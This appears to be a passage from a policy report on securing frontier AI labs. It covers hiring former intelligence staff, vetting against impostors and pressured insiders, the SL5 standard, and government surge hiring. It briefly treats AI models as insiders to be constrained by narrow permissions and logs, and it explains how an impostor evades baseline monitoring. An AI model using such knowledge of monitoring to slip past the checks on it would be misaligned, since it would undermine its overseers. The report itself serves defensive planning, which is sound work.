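They may also have seen a programme fail. Edward Snowden copied NSA files after the order took effect, and in 2016 a CIA programmer took a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. A CIA task force later found that the programmer's unit had put building tools ahead of securing its own systems. People now make much the same complaint about AI labs. Interviewers could ask candidates what their old programme missed.

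Former government staff also know how to run a secure building. They have had to let in repair technicians while keeping their phones out, and check that contractors shielded the walls behind the panelling. The labs have begun to introduce similar controls. According to a Financial Times investigation that Constantin summarises, OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of its offices. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

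A lab designs a secure building only once every few years, so it might do better to hire a firm for the design. McEvoy's *Why Data Centers Want James Bond–Style Security Consultants* describes a small group of companies that do this work for data centres. The lab would still need its own manager to run the building.

Former offensive staff can test a lab's defences as a state would attack them. An ordinary test might last two weeks and exclude the lab's suppliers, offices and employees' homes, all of which a state would target. A more realistic test would run for months and exploit several small weaknesses together. Former offensive staff can also tell a lab which threats are too expensive or unreliable for a state to use, which may save the lab more money than finding any flaw would. But they can't bring classified tools with them. Thiergart suggests that the intelligence agencies themselves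 could test the labs' defences, which would partly solve this problem.

### What transfers badly

Thiergart objects to copying government practices such as slow clearances and strict separation of information. These objections are based on informal contact with the companies, but recent events support some of them.

CISA's recruitment shows how slow government hiring can be. At the end of March 2026, the agency got permission to hire 329 people for "critical" positions. In late August, Cybersecurity Dive could not establish whether any of them had been hired. A frontier lab may release a new model in those five months. Thiergart would rather have the labs accept anyone who wants to help the United States and can pass a new kind of check, which has not yet been designed.

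The argument about separating information is more balanced. Employees of an intelligence agency normally see only the projects they work on. According to AsiaOne's sources, OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anybody with access could see the details of many unrelated projects. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI responds that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

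A recruit from the NSA would be right to object to such a repository. But putting each of the imaginary lab's 300 researchers in a separate compartment would stop them from catching mistakes in each other's code. It would be more useful to identify the few secrets that are both valuable and small, such as a training method that fits on one page, and restrict access to those.

Government staff may also be used to slower change. An agency may spend months approving software for a classified network and then leave it unchanged for years, whereas a lab changes its code many times a day. The automatic checks that Google and Amazon use suit a lab better than an approval board. A former government engineer who knows what a state would attack could therefore work well with a former cloud engineer who knows how to build the defence.

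Security officers have less authority in a company than in an agency, where they can suspend someone's access at once and an employee who loses a clearance may lose a career. A security recruiter quoted by 虎嗅网 said that corporate security teams have no veto and executives do as they please. In the same article, Verkada's chief security officer, a former State Department official, recommended financial checks and, if necessary, lie-detector tests for companies whose work affects national security. US law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, with narrow exceptions, so a former agency investigator has to learn which familiar methods are illegal for private employers.

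Counterintelligence also depends on understanding human motives such as debt, resentment, vanity or fear for a relative. Thiergart wants labs to treat AI models as a new kind of insider, but models have no finances to check or relatives to threaten. Narrow permissions and good logs work on both people and models, but background checks and interviews mostly don't work on models. A career in counterintelligence does little to prepare someone to decide what to use instead.

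### Whom the labs have hired

The news coverage of "ex-spies" at AI labs mixes at least five kinds of appointment:

| Kind of appointment | Examples | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Board members and advisers | Paul Nakasone at OpenAI; David Cohen, Dave Luber and Roy Blunt at Anthropic | Questions for management and contacts in government, but almost no engineering |
| Security managers | Aristedes Mahairas at OpenAI | Direction of corporate security |
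| Investigators | Anthropic's "internal risk" staff; OpenAI's global security investigators | Cases about employees, suppliers and outside threats |
| Engineers | Posts in threat intelligence and insider-threat detection | Software that finds intruders and unusual behaviour |
| Staff for classified contracts | OpenAI's special programmes security manager | Permission to work for intelligence and military customers |

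The best-known names are in the first row. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council, set up in 2025, includes Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA; and Blunt, a former senator. They may persuade a chief executive to take espionage seriously, but they will not do engineering work such as rewriting the program that controls access to the weights, so their appointments are weak evidence of a lab's security.

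Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has held an operational job as OpenAI's global head of corporate security since August 2025. The Financial Times also found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. A CIA hire could be a case officer, an analyst or a programmer, so it is unclear how much engineering capacity OpenAI gained.

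OpenAI advertises for a *Senior Global Security Investigator* with at least eight years of experience in counterintelligence, forensics or a similar field, who can lead cases lasting several months. Anthropic advertises a similar job for an insider-risk investigator, who would also assess outside threats to employees and use Claude to speed up investigations.

OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* is an engineering post within the security team. Its *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* role involves building tools as well as looking for people who are trying to break into the company's systems or misuse its models. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic asks candidates for its threat-intelligence engineer role to have five years of experience, deep knowledge of a particular state or major criminal group, and the ability to write production-quality Python.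 Many good intelligence analysts would meet the first two requirements but not the Python one.

Some recruits will do classified government work rather than protect models. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* listing calls for Top Secret eligibility, access to intelligence material and a recent counterintelligence lie-detector test, all of which matter for such work. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush for former intelligence staff to contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which AI companies want in case their market values fall. A lab can therefore have many employees with clearances but few who protect its model weights.

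The workforce data company Revelio Labs counted 22 counterintelligence hires at OpenAI in 2026 up to mid-November, up from nine in 2025, and 16 at Nvidia. Anthropic's 33 bring the total to 71. Hires are counted by job function, so some of the 71 may have come from banks or other technology companies rather than intelligence or cyber defence agencies.

Pay has risen, but so have the requirements. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years of experience at $140,000 to $275,000, according to 虎嗅网. The senior post now pays $230,400 to $500,000 before shares. The midpoint rose by about three-quarters, but OpenAI is asking for more than twice the experience, so the comparison doesn't measure how much pay has risen for someone equally experienced. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk management company, told Reuters that demand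 exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. He has a commercial interest in that claim because his company sells such expertise, but he also knows the market firsthand.

Ordinary engineers still do most of the rebuilding. One of AsiaOne's sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Former intelligence staff can help these engineers decide what to fix first, but a few dozen investigators could not have done the rebuilding themselves.

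### Impostors and pressured staff

Before its November 2026 share listing, Anthropic warned investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. The risk has grown because a small group can now make many convincing applications. Generative AI can forge documents, write applications and supply answers during a live remote interview, as TechRadar's *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline* explains.

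The article's title refers to a weakness in common monitoring software. The software learns how an employee normally behaves and raises an alert when that behaviour changes, for instance when someone who usually opens 20 files a day opens 2,000. An impostor who copies a little too much from the first day never triggers the alert, because the software treats this as normal. Comparing new employees with others in the same job can help, but a lab would much rather catch the impostor before they start work.

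Former counterintelligence staff can help design the checks. The lab could meet every candidate for a sensitive post in person, compare their face with their identity documents, and look up former employers' phone numbers itself instead of using those on the CV. It could send the work laptop only to a verified address, and keep new staff away from the weights for their first months. None of this requires a clearance, and most of it costs little.

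Citizenship is a poor substitute for vetting, because many of the labs' researchers are foreign, a hostile intelligence service can recruit an American, and US law restricts discrimination by nationality in hiring. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that labs adapt technology control plans, which companies in other sectors have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to technology under export controls. Such a plan sets out who may see what and how the company checks them. The article also covers the employment and privacy rules that limit these checks, and recommends that the government help with vetting, as the administration has promised.

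Even perfect checks before hiring would miss people who come under pressure later. Anthropic also warns in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff after they join. For example, the security police might visit a researcher's parents abroad. The lab can help only if the researcher tells someone, which is unlikely if the researcher expects to lose the job. A good counterintelligence officer makes it easy to report such an approach before the person has done anything wrong.

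Aggressive investigations can undermine this trust. According to 虎嗅网, which cites foreign media, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 after a leak investigation in which its security team went through their personal phones. The researchers denied leaking and said in an open letter that the dismissals damaged the company's open culture. OpenAI said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, employees who get a strange message from abroad may now hesitate to show their phones to the security team.

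Foreign intelligence services also target former officials. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) describes a network of fake companies, probably tied to China, that looked for former federal employees. One company offered a former senior State Department official money to analyse US plans for Venezuela, weeks before a major American operation there. A lab that hires from intelligence agencies may be hiring people whom foreign services have already identified.

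### How many people are leaving government

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in December, a fall of 28%, according to MeriTalk. The acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that numbers had dropped further during a government shutdown in 2026, so the usual description of the loss as "about a third" is roughly right. More than a dozen senior leaders had left by June 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025).

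The agency is trying to grow again. In September 2026 roughly 250 recruits had tentative offers and were waiting for a start date, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They still needed clearance, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security wants to hire about 600 people in all, although the administration's budget for 2027 proposed cutting nearly 900 posts. If all 250 started, CISA would still be several hundred people short of its old size.

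It is much harder to say how many of the roughly 900 people who left CISA could protect a frontier lab. The agency's staff advised local governments, ran exercises with utilities, protected elections and coordinated warnings about software flaws. The losses included its counter-ransomware initiative, according to *US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly in dire shape amid Trump cuts* (Whittaker, 2026). People who hunted intruders on federal networks have skills a lab needs, but someone who organised meetings with water companies probably doesn't. Five House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to investigate, partly because so little is known about the effect of the cuts and how the agency will replace lost skills (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026).

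If, as a rough guess, one in twenty of those who left had worked directly against state intruders, that would be about 45 people, slightly fewer than the 50 that five labs at SL4 would need. But most of the departures happened by mid-2025, so these people have probably found other jobs by now, and a lab would have to recruit them from their new employers.

The NSA is larger and closer to what labs need. It planned to start a reorganisation in October 2026 that would create five new organisations for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence (DiMolfetta, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, 2026). Nakasone called the change "probably necessary" but said the outcome would depend on how the agency carried it out.

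The Star's *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears* (2017) reported that, during an earlier reorganisation, the NSA had about 36,000 staff and was losing just under 6% of them a year, which is roughly 2,000 people. Those leaving included linguists, accountants and mathematicians as well as hackers, so only a fraction would have suited a lab. Even so, a few per cent of them each year would have been enough to fill RAND's quota for several labs. The figures are nearly ten years old and don't show how many people are leaving now.

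Retirement could add to the supply. Nakasone said the average age in the government's national security workforce was 47, half were over 50 and 13.5% could retire immediately. These figures cover the whole workforce, not only the NSA. Someone with a pension and 25 years of service can afford to join a non-profit, but may have spent the last ten years managing budgets rather than doing engineering. The engineers Chaver describes are more likely to be in their thirties or forties, too young for a full pension. Federal cybersecurity staff may soon face pay cuts.

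### Leaving government, step by step

Before applying to a lab, US federal employees have to check whether their current work affects it. While negotiating for a job with a company, they must stay out of official matters that affect its finances. An NSA engineer evaluating Anthropic's products, for example, would have to hand over that work before discussing a job there. Agency ethics offices give written advice, and it is sensible to ask for it before the first interview.

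Intelligence staff usually also have to submit their CV for review, because it describes their work. The reviewer may replace the name of an operation with a phrase such as "led a technical team", so a lab that automatically rejects vague CVs may miss some of its best candidates.

After leaving, most engineers can start at a lab immediately. The main federal restrictions concern dealings with the government on the new employer's behalf:

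- **Cases they worked on:** they may never represent the lab to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial part.
- **Cases they supervised:** the ban lasts two years if the matter was merely under their responsibility during their last year.
- **Senior officials:** they may not lobby their old agency for one year, or longer for the most senior.
- **Foreign employers:** former intelligence staff in sensitive posts generally may not do security-related work for a foreign government for 30 months, and never for certain countries, including China and Russia.

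Officials who handled large contracts may face a one-year ban on taking pay from the contractor. Such rules don't normally stop an engineer from designing a lab's network. They matter much more for someone whose main value to the lab is their contacts at the Pentagon.

Former agency staff must keep secrets indefinitely. They can use their general skills and discuss anything the government has officially released, but leaked information remains classified, so they may have to stay silent about something that has been widely reported. A former NSA engineer may therefore advise against a certain network switch and be unable to explain why. The lab can ask the engineer for a reason based on public information that supports the same decision, or ask the agency to brief someone with a clearance.

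Interviewers should avoid questions about past targets. They could instead give the candidate a diagram of an imaginary company and ask how a patient attacker would get in, which defences would hinder the attacker and which the attacker would ignore. This lets the candidate show judgement without describing a real operation.

Former CIA and NSA employees, and many others who had access to intelligence material, must for the rest of their lives submit books, articles and talks about related subjects to a review board before making them public. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed the government to take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim that it contained secrets. The review requirement can be a serious drawback for a think tank that expects quick reports or a standards group that works in public. Authors can reduce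 the delay by agreeing with the reviewers early on which subjects need approval.

A security clearance depends on the holder's job, so access ends on the last day of work, after a briefing about continuing duties. A new employer can often have the clearance restored within about two years without a full new investigation, but only if the employer is approved for classified work and the new post requires access. A specialist who joins OpenAI's classified programmes may therefore keep a clearance, while one who guards model weights on an unclassified network loses access. Returning may become easier as the US moves from checks every few years to continuous checks under Trusted Workforce 2.0, which the Senate Intelligence Committee examined in a 2024 hearing, *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0*.

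Britain has stricter rules on disclosure. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, former members of the intelligence agencies commit an offence if they disclose anything about that work without permission, even if the disclosure does no harm. Depending on their seniority, officials may also need approval for a new job for up to two years after leaving. OpenAI advertises a version of its *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* job in London, so there is some local demand for former agency staff.

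Israeli candidates are much younger. Unit 8200 takes talented conscripts at about 18, and many technical specialists sign on for several more years. They may leave at 25 with more practice against real opponents than an American engineer of 35, so a lab that insists on ten years of employment would needlessly exclude some of them. They often join or found security companies. They too must keep secrets, and Israeli export controls can require a licence before they share military know-how with a foreign company.

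### Does this recruitment weaken public defence?

Taxpayers pay to train these specialists, and AI companies can pay them far more than any agency can. While CISA's workforce shrank, it was responding to a hacking campaign against American water utilities that officials link to Iran. A lab that hires an experienced responder from CISA can better protect its model, but the move may leave a town's water supply less protected. This hiring may also hurt the labs, which rely on the government for warnings about foreign spies. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies, but some executives already find the assistance one-sided.

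The administration's plan to hire about 600 people after CISA's cuts suggests that losing at least some of the staff who left harmed public defence. Not everyone agrees. At an earlier congressional hearing covered by Utility Dive, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee praised the agency's then acting director for "doing more with less".

The labs can fairly reply that they didn't cause most of the losses. Anthropic and OpenAI together made 55 counterintelligence hires in 2026, not all of them from government, while CISA alone lost about 900 people in 2025 as the administration cut it back. Hiring someone an agency has already pushed out doesn't add to that agency's losses.

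Other employers, some of them foreign, are also recruiting these people. A general from the United Arab Emirates invited an entire Pentagon technology team that was about to resign to move to Abu Dhabi and work on AI for the UAE's defence ministry, according to Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI*. For the American public, it is probably better if they work at a US lab. Protecting frontier models is also partly a public service, because a hostile state could use a stolen model against the same utilities that CISA protects.

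These replies work well for people who lost their jobs in 2025 and for those about to retire, but they are much weaker for an NSA specialist who would otherwise have stayed. Losing even two people who understand a particular foreign hacking group can seriously damage an agency, just as losing two of its few firmware specialists can damage a cloud provider. The agency's loss is harder to repair while recruits wait for clearances.

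A lab could reduce the loss to agencies by approaching people who have already left and agreeing to a long handover with those who haven't. It could also let staff return to government during a crisis, an arrangement that LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) envisages for technical experts more generally. A funder could pay for junior staff to train under retired specialists, which would add people without taking any from an agency.

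## Bringing lab experience to non-profits, start-ups and government

Engineers with security experience at a frontier lab are almost certainly rarer than those from cloud providers or government, because the labs' security teams are new. Anthropic's had only two part-time members in 2022. Outside organisations find it hard to do without these engineers. A lab's own security engineer can ask a research team how it works, but a non-profit that designs defences for labs has to learn this from someone who has worked at one.

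### From a policy paper to a working defence

In Chaver's account, a policy institute defines a problem, a technical organisation develops a solution, and the labs adopt it. Lab experience helps at each stage, for different reasons.

Lab experience helps staff at a policy institute make realistic recommendations. For example, RAND's experts disagreed about whether a lab could limit direct access to its weights to 50 people. An engineer who has managed such access can say who would lose it under that limit and what work they would have to stop doing.

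Technical organisations need more detailed knowledge of a lab's systems, because the lab will adopt only what fits them. Chaver also wants these organisations to have people who can attack a design the way a state would.

Suppose a start-up builds a device that sits at the edge of a training cluster and inspects everything that leaves, at up to 10 gigabits a second. It works well on the start-up's own servers. The imaginary lab with the 2-terabyte model then tries it. This lab saves a checkpoint every hour and stores it in another building. Each checkpoint also contains the extra values that the training software needs to resume, which bring it to 12 terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, one checkpoint takes two hours and 40 minutes to pass through the device.

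The lab could save checkpoints less often and lose more work whenever the cluster fails. It could also route the checkpoints around the device, but then the device wouldn't inspect the files most worth stealing. More likely, the lab would send the device back. Someone who had looked after a training cluster would have asked about checkpoints before the start-up chose its hardware. An afternoon of advice might have been enough, so an outside organisation doesn't always need to hire a lab engineer full-time.

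Adoption often depends on standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains why ordinary standards don't fit AI data centres well. Monitoring tools that work in corporate IT may not cope with the amount of data, and shutting out an intruder is a harder decision when it means losing expensive computing time. Until an AI-specific standard exists, the foundation recommends starting from an established one and adding to it, as the SL5 standard does with the NIST catalogue. The people who write the additions need to know how much data a training run moves and what an hour's interruption costs.

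Chaver also distinguishes between drafting a law or standard and persuading officials to use it. Persuading them means explaining the problem to congressional staff and regulators and revising the proposal after they respond. A former lab engineer can tell these officials which of the labs' objections are serious.

### How outside organisations learn about labs

RAND relied mainly on interviews for its 2024 report on model weights. According to Chaver, the report's security levels have become a voluntary industry standard and appear in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nevo later based the proposal for a national SL5 programme on them. Interviews were evidently enough to define the problem in terms that labs would accept, though reaching a security level is much harder for a lab than mentioning it in a policy.

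The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also gets some of its knowledge second-hand. Cara Labrador, a senior researcher on its Frontier Security team, came from a Washington advisory firm, where she helped technology companies, including frontier model developers, with policy and national security questions. The institute's best-known success, location verification for chips, depended on a chip maker rather than a lab, so it may have needed less inside knowledge of labs than a new way to store model weights would.

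Irregular learns about labs through its contracts to test them and its joint work with Anthropic. A paying customer has good reason to explain what it needs, but it can also insist on secrecy. A company that depends on a few labs for its income may also hesitate to criticise them in public. Lessons from one lab may therefore be slow to reach the others.

The SL5 Task Force draws on people from other organisations. It began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, with about 50 participants, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. An executive track of lab decision-makers, data centre operators, chip providers and officials looked for obstacles to SL5. A technical track of engineers and researchers had separate groups for machines, networks, software, suppliers and staff. By March 2026 the technical track alone had 100 people, including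 security engineers from frontier labs.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* thanks 19 contributors by name. Five of them work at Anthropic or OpenAI, including Jason Clinton and Dane Stuckey, who have both served as chief information security officers. The list also includes Vijay Bolina, who used to hold the same job at Google DeepMind; Omer Nevo, Irregular's chief technology officer; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA.

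The standard was written by people with other backgrounds. Before the task force, Thiergart led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart*. A colleague who goes by the name Guy used to look for flaws in the software of small devices. Neither profile mentions a security job at a frontier lab. The standard is therefore evidence that a small team without such experience can produce detailed work if enough lab employees help.

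This dependence could make the standard too lenient, since lab employees may prefer rules that suit their employers. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Annual Report 2025* includes an anecdote in which an unnamed security chief at a lab encouraged the institute to keep pushing for stricter requirements. The standard's ban on much of what researchers now do with model weights is better evidence that the labs didn't simply write their own rules.

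Thiergart now runs Security Level 5, which calls itself an "AI Security Tech Lab". It is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs and plans a prototype with them this year, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research fellowship MATS. One of its projects is to measure how much an isolated network slows researchers down. This could be very useful, because labs and security experts now argue about the slowdown mostly from guesswork. Security Level 5 also advises labs directly, according to the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*.

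Interviews, advisers and contracts can therefore replace lab experience to some extent, but they work best when an organisation already knows what to ask. Any lab engineer would have given the start-up with the inspection device a correct answer about checkpoints, but the start-up didn't know that checkpoints mattered.

### Who has left a lab's security team

Few people are publicly known to have moved from lab security to an outside organisation. The clearest example is Jeffrey Ladish, who went from Anthropic's security team to running Palisade Research. Bolina contributed to the SL5 standard after leaving DeepMind, but the standard doesn't list his current employer. Steven Adler went from OpenAI to a non-profit that works on AI standards, a field close to security.

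None of these is a clear case of a mid-career engineer leaving a lab to build defences elsewhere. Engineers attract less publicity than founders and security chiefs, so there may be more such moves than the public record shows. But the number can't be large, because most of the labs' security staff joined in the last few years and many would give up valuable shares by leaving. They can also help an outside project without resigning, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff did with the SL5 standard.

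Outside organisations also compete with investors for senior people. Phil Venables, another contributor to the standard, left his job as security chief of Google Cloud and is now a partner at the venture capital firm Ballistic Ventures. He can fund security start-ups there, which may help the field more than building one product would, but doesn't add an engineer to any of them.

### Working in a lab or outside it

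Security work inside a lab has the most direct effect. An engineer there can find an account with too much access and fix it the next day, which protects a real model. An outside organisation may spend two years on a design that no lab ever uses.

Knowledge of a lab also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left Anthropic in March 2026 missed that spring's security overhaul. A year later, they could be wrong about how a lab works without realizing it. Staying also helps when only two or three people understand an important system, because the lab would be less secure for months after one of them left.

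The best argument for leaving a lab is that lab teams concentrate on urgent problems, while the slowest parts of SL5 take years. Several labs could use the same secure chip or building design, and none has much reason to fund it alone. An outside engineer can work with every lab and publish the results, but a lab employee normally can't show a competitor how the lab protects its models.

One more engineer also makes a bigger difference in a small organisation. The Institute for Security and Technology's page lists six people on the SL5 team, including the institute's chief executive. An engineer from a lab would be the seventh, and perhaps the only one who had run security for a training cluster. At the imaginary lab, the same engineer is one of 150 security staff.

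For most engineers, the choice should probably depend on whether a lab has agreed to test what the outside organisation wants to build. Testing with a lab lets the engineer keep learning how labs work and correct mistakes early. Without it, the engineer has to rely on today's knowledge still being right when the product is ready. The engineer may also want to ask whether the organisation has anyone who can attack the design, since few engineers are good at breaking their own designs.

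The type of organisation matters too. Chaver suggests three:

- **A non-profit that develops technology for public use.** This suits a defence that labs will need later but won't pay for yet. Chaver's example is the Lean FRO, which develops the proof checker Lean.
- **A consultancy that builds prototypes to order.** It can show officials that something is possible, and a larger company can then manufacture it.
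- **A start-up that sells its own product.** This works where labs will pay for a partial improvement now, and where early sales make the final version cheaper or better.

Leaving a lab is less risky than it may seem because the five problems on Chaver's list share many techniques. An engineer whose project turns out to be impossible should be able to switch to another fairly easily. Those who are unsure can stay at the lab and give a few hours a week to an outside working group, if their employer allows it. However, the lab's emergencies will come first, and an outside project can't depend on someone who might be unavailable for a month.

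### What governments lack

Governments need people with lab experience to check what the labs tell them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than US national security leaders do. It proposes measures including classified threat briefings for labs and a lead agency for AI security. Both would work well only with officials who understand how labs operate.

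*Building AI Surge Capacity* is the most detailed study of how the US government could bring in such people quickly. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wrote it with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA, a British organisation. It covers emergencies in which an agency needs outside experts for days or weeks, such as the theft of a frontier model or a hidden backdoor in software that runs the power grid.

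The paper draws on interviews with current and former US officials who had worked on AI policy and national security, consultations with experts outside government, and material published by agencies and companies. It compares hiring rules by whom an agency can hire, how long hiring takes, who pays, what work the person may do and who has a conflict of interest.

The study concludes that the vast majority of America's AI security experts work outside government, mostly in companies. Frontier labs employ hundreds of people on alignment, safety and security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which one interviewee considered the government's leading group for assessing AI, had just over 20 staff when the study came out. Another interviewee said that the agencies responsible for cybersecurity were acutely short of people who could manage projects involving both AI and security.

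This conclusion is probably right, but the study can't show how many infrastructure security engineers the government lacks. It counts many kinds of expert, including people who study the inner workings of models or write safety cases, and security engineering is one of nine categories in its list of skills. It also covers only US citizens, because others can't normally get clearances, and it describes any map of experts outside government as a best guess. Companies don't like to reveal whom they employ, and the government has no complete list of its cleared AI security staff. The NSA, which may have the most relevant people, keeps their number secret.

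### How long it takes to bring in an expert

Suppose thieves copy a lab's model weights, and an agency wants help from a security engineer at another lab. The engineer is a US citizen but doesn't have the clearance needed to read intelligence about the thieves.

The quickest existing ways for a federal agency to hire someone each have a drawback. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff from universities and non-profits, but not from for-profit companies, which rules out Anthropic and OpenAI. An agency can appoint a consultant from anywhere, but not to do work that its regular employees already do. It can also hire under Schedule A, a set of exceptions to the normal competition for federal jobs, but the exception that best fits an emergency limits the person to 60 days' service a year.

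According to LawAI and its partners, even these fast routes routinely take three to six months. A Top Secret clearance with access to specially protected intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. With these figures, the engineer's wait would be roughly as follows:

| Situation when the crisis begins | Hiring or contract | Clearance | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules, one step after the other | 3–6 months | 6–12 months or more | 9–18 months or more |
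| Present rules, both steps at once | 3–6 months | 6–12 months or more | 6–12 months or more |
| New law allows hiring within weeks, clearances stay the same | Weeks | 6–12 months or more | 6–12 months or more |
| Contract in place, engineer already cleared | Weeks, or up to 2 months | Done | Weeks, or up to 2 months |
| Engineer already hired as a reservist and cleared | Done | Done | Days |

Accounts, computers and building passes normally take a few more weeks unless the agency has arranged them in advance.

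If an agency already runs hiring and clearance at the same time, faster hiring alone would therefore save no time, because the clearance takes longer. The study suggests processing AI security experts' clearances first and using interim clearances more often, which let people start work after an initial check. Interim clearances can save several months, and one interviewee said that the Defense Department had cut the time to process them to days or weeks. But some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so much that they can hardly do the job.

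Agencies often reject people who have used illegal drugs in the past year, including marijuana in states that allow it. Several experts thought this excluded or discouraged many candidates from Silicon Valley. The study also suggests that agencies could consider a shorter period of past drug use or grant waivers to people with essential skills.

Prearranged contracts would help sooner, because agencies could set them up without a new law. An agency would choose several companies in advance, have their experts cleared, and order work when it needed it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already buys disaster services this way. The study also describes "zero-hour" contracts, which keep an expert available but pay only for the hours worked. Setting up the main contract still takes several months or more, and an order under it can take up to two months. That may be fast enough to rebuild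 a damaged system but too slow to stop an attack.

Congress could create a special hiring authority for AI security experts, which often takes only a sentence or two in a larger bill. It could also let agencies borrow staff from companies, as the Defense Department already can under a law passed for the 2017 budget year. The study recommends considering limits on such loans, such as a maximum length, reports to Congress or a ban on borrowed staff making policy, because a company could otherwise influence the officials who regulate it.

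The most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would stay in their ordinary jobs, get security clearances in advance and train together perhaps twice a year. The United States tried something similar during the Cold War with the National Defense Executive Reserve, a group of business leaders that no president ever activated. A 1983 government report found that it had few members, irregular training, little money and vague assignments. A new corps could fail in the same way if Congress set it up and then lost interest.

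Employers may also refuse to release staff for a reserve. After a theft at one lab, the others will want to keep their best security engineers at work. A reserve would need several people from different employers for each skill, including some from non-profits and federally funded research centres, where more staff already have clearances. The choice of agency also matters, because researchers at frontier labs told the study's interviewers they would be less likely to join a programme run by the Department of Homeland Security.

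After an AI model is stolen, an agency can consult an engineer who doesn't yet have a clearance. It could show the engineer an unclassified description of the stolen files and ask what a thief would need to run the model. This wouldn't replace full access to the intelligence, but it could help in the first week.

### Shares and conflicts of interest

Lab engineers often hold shares worth far more than a government salary, and those shares can disqualify them from the work they know best. Federal criminal law bars officials from participating personally and substantially in a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. A share award can create a conflict as soon as someone receives it, even before it vests.

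Suppose a model is stolen from Anthropic, and a government agency has to decide whether to make the company suspend its service. An Anthropic engineer understands the affected systems but would normally need a waiver under conflict-of-interest law to help make the decision. An OpenAI engineer would learn a competitor's secrets, and OpenAI might gain customers from a suspension, so the same law could exclude that person too. The agency might do better to let Anthropic's engineers answer questions as Anthropic employees and ask someone from a non-profit or research centre to judge the answers.

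People who expect to work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year can become special government employees. Unlike regular officials, they can keep their normal salary from the lab, and some other ethics rules are looser for them. But the criminal law on financial interests still applies. Selling their shares in the lab would solve that problem, though few people would do so for two weeks' work.

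The rules for individual employees mostly don't apply to contractors, which is one reason the study favours contracts. The agency must still check whether the contractor's company could gain an unfair advantage. Contractors may advise but can't make decisions on the government's behalf or direct its employees, so the agency still needs enough permanent experts of its own to notice bad advice.

Non-profits and start-ups have no equivalent law. A former lab engineer who still owns shares in the lab could profit from a standard that the lab already meets and its competitors don't. These organisations can ask for a list of such holdings, publish the relevant ones, and have someone else make decisions that would clearly help the old employer. Excluding all shareholders would be a mistake, since almost everyone with recent lab experience owns shares in a lab.

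### What former lab staff can reveal

Like former cloud engineers, former lab engineers may use their general skills but not their old employer's secrets. For example, a former lab engineer could advise the start-up with the inspection device to find out how large its customers' checkpoints are and how often they save them. It is less clear what the engineer may reveal about a design that failed at the lab for unpublished reasons.

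A lab can help outside organisations by publishing a simulated training run that moves data as a real one does but contains no real model. They could then test their products without learning the lab's methods. If the lab lends an engineer to one of these organisations, the two can agree in writing what the engineer may discuss, who will own any new design and whether the organisation can publish the results.

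Engineers should also read what they sign when they leave a lab. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away vested shares from departing staff who didn't promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after journalists reported it. An engineer bound by such a promise would be of little use to an auditor or a policy institute.

These duties still apply in government work. US trade secret law protects people who confidentially report a suspected crime to officials, but it doesn't let an engineer on loan to an agency explain how the lab protects its models. The agency would need the lab's consent or a legal power to demand the information. The lab also has some protection, because federal employees can go to prison for disclosing a company's secrets without authorisation.

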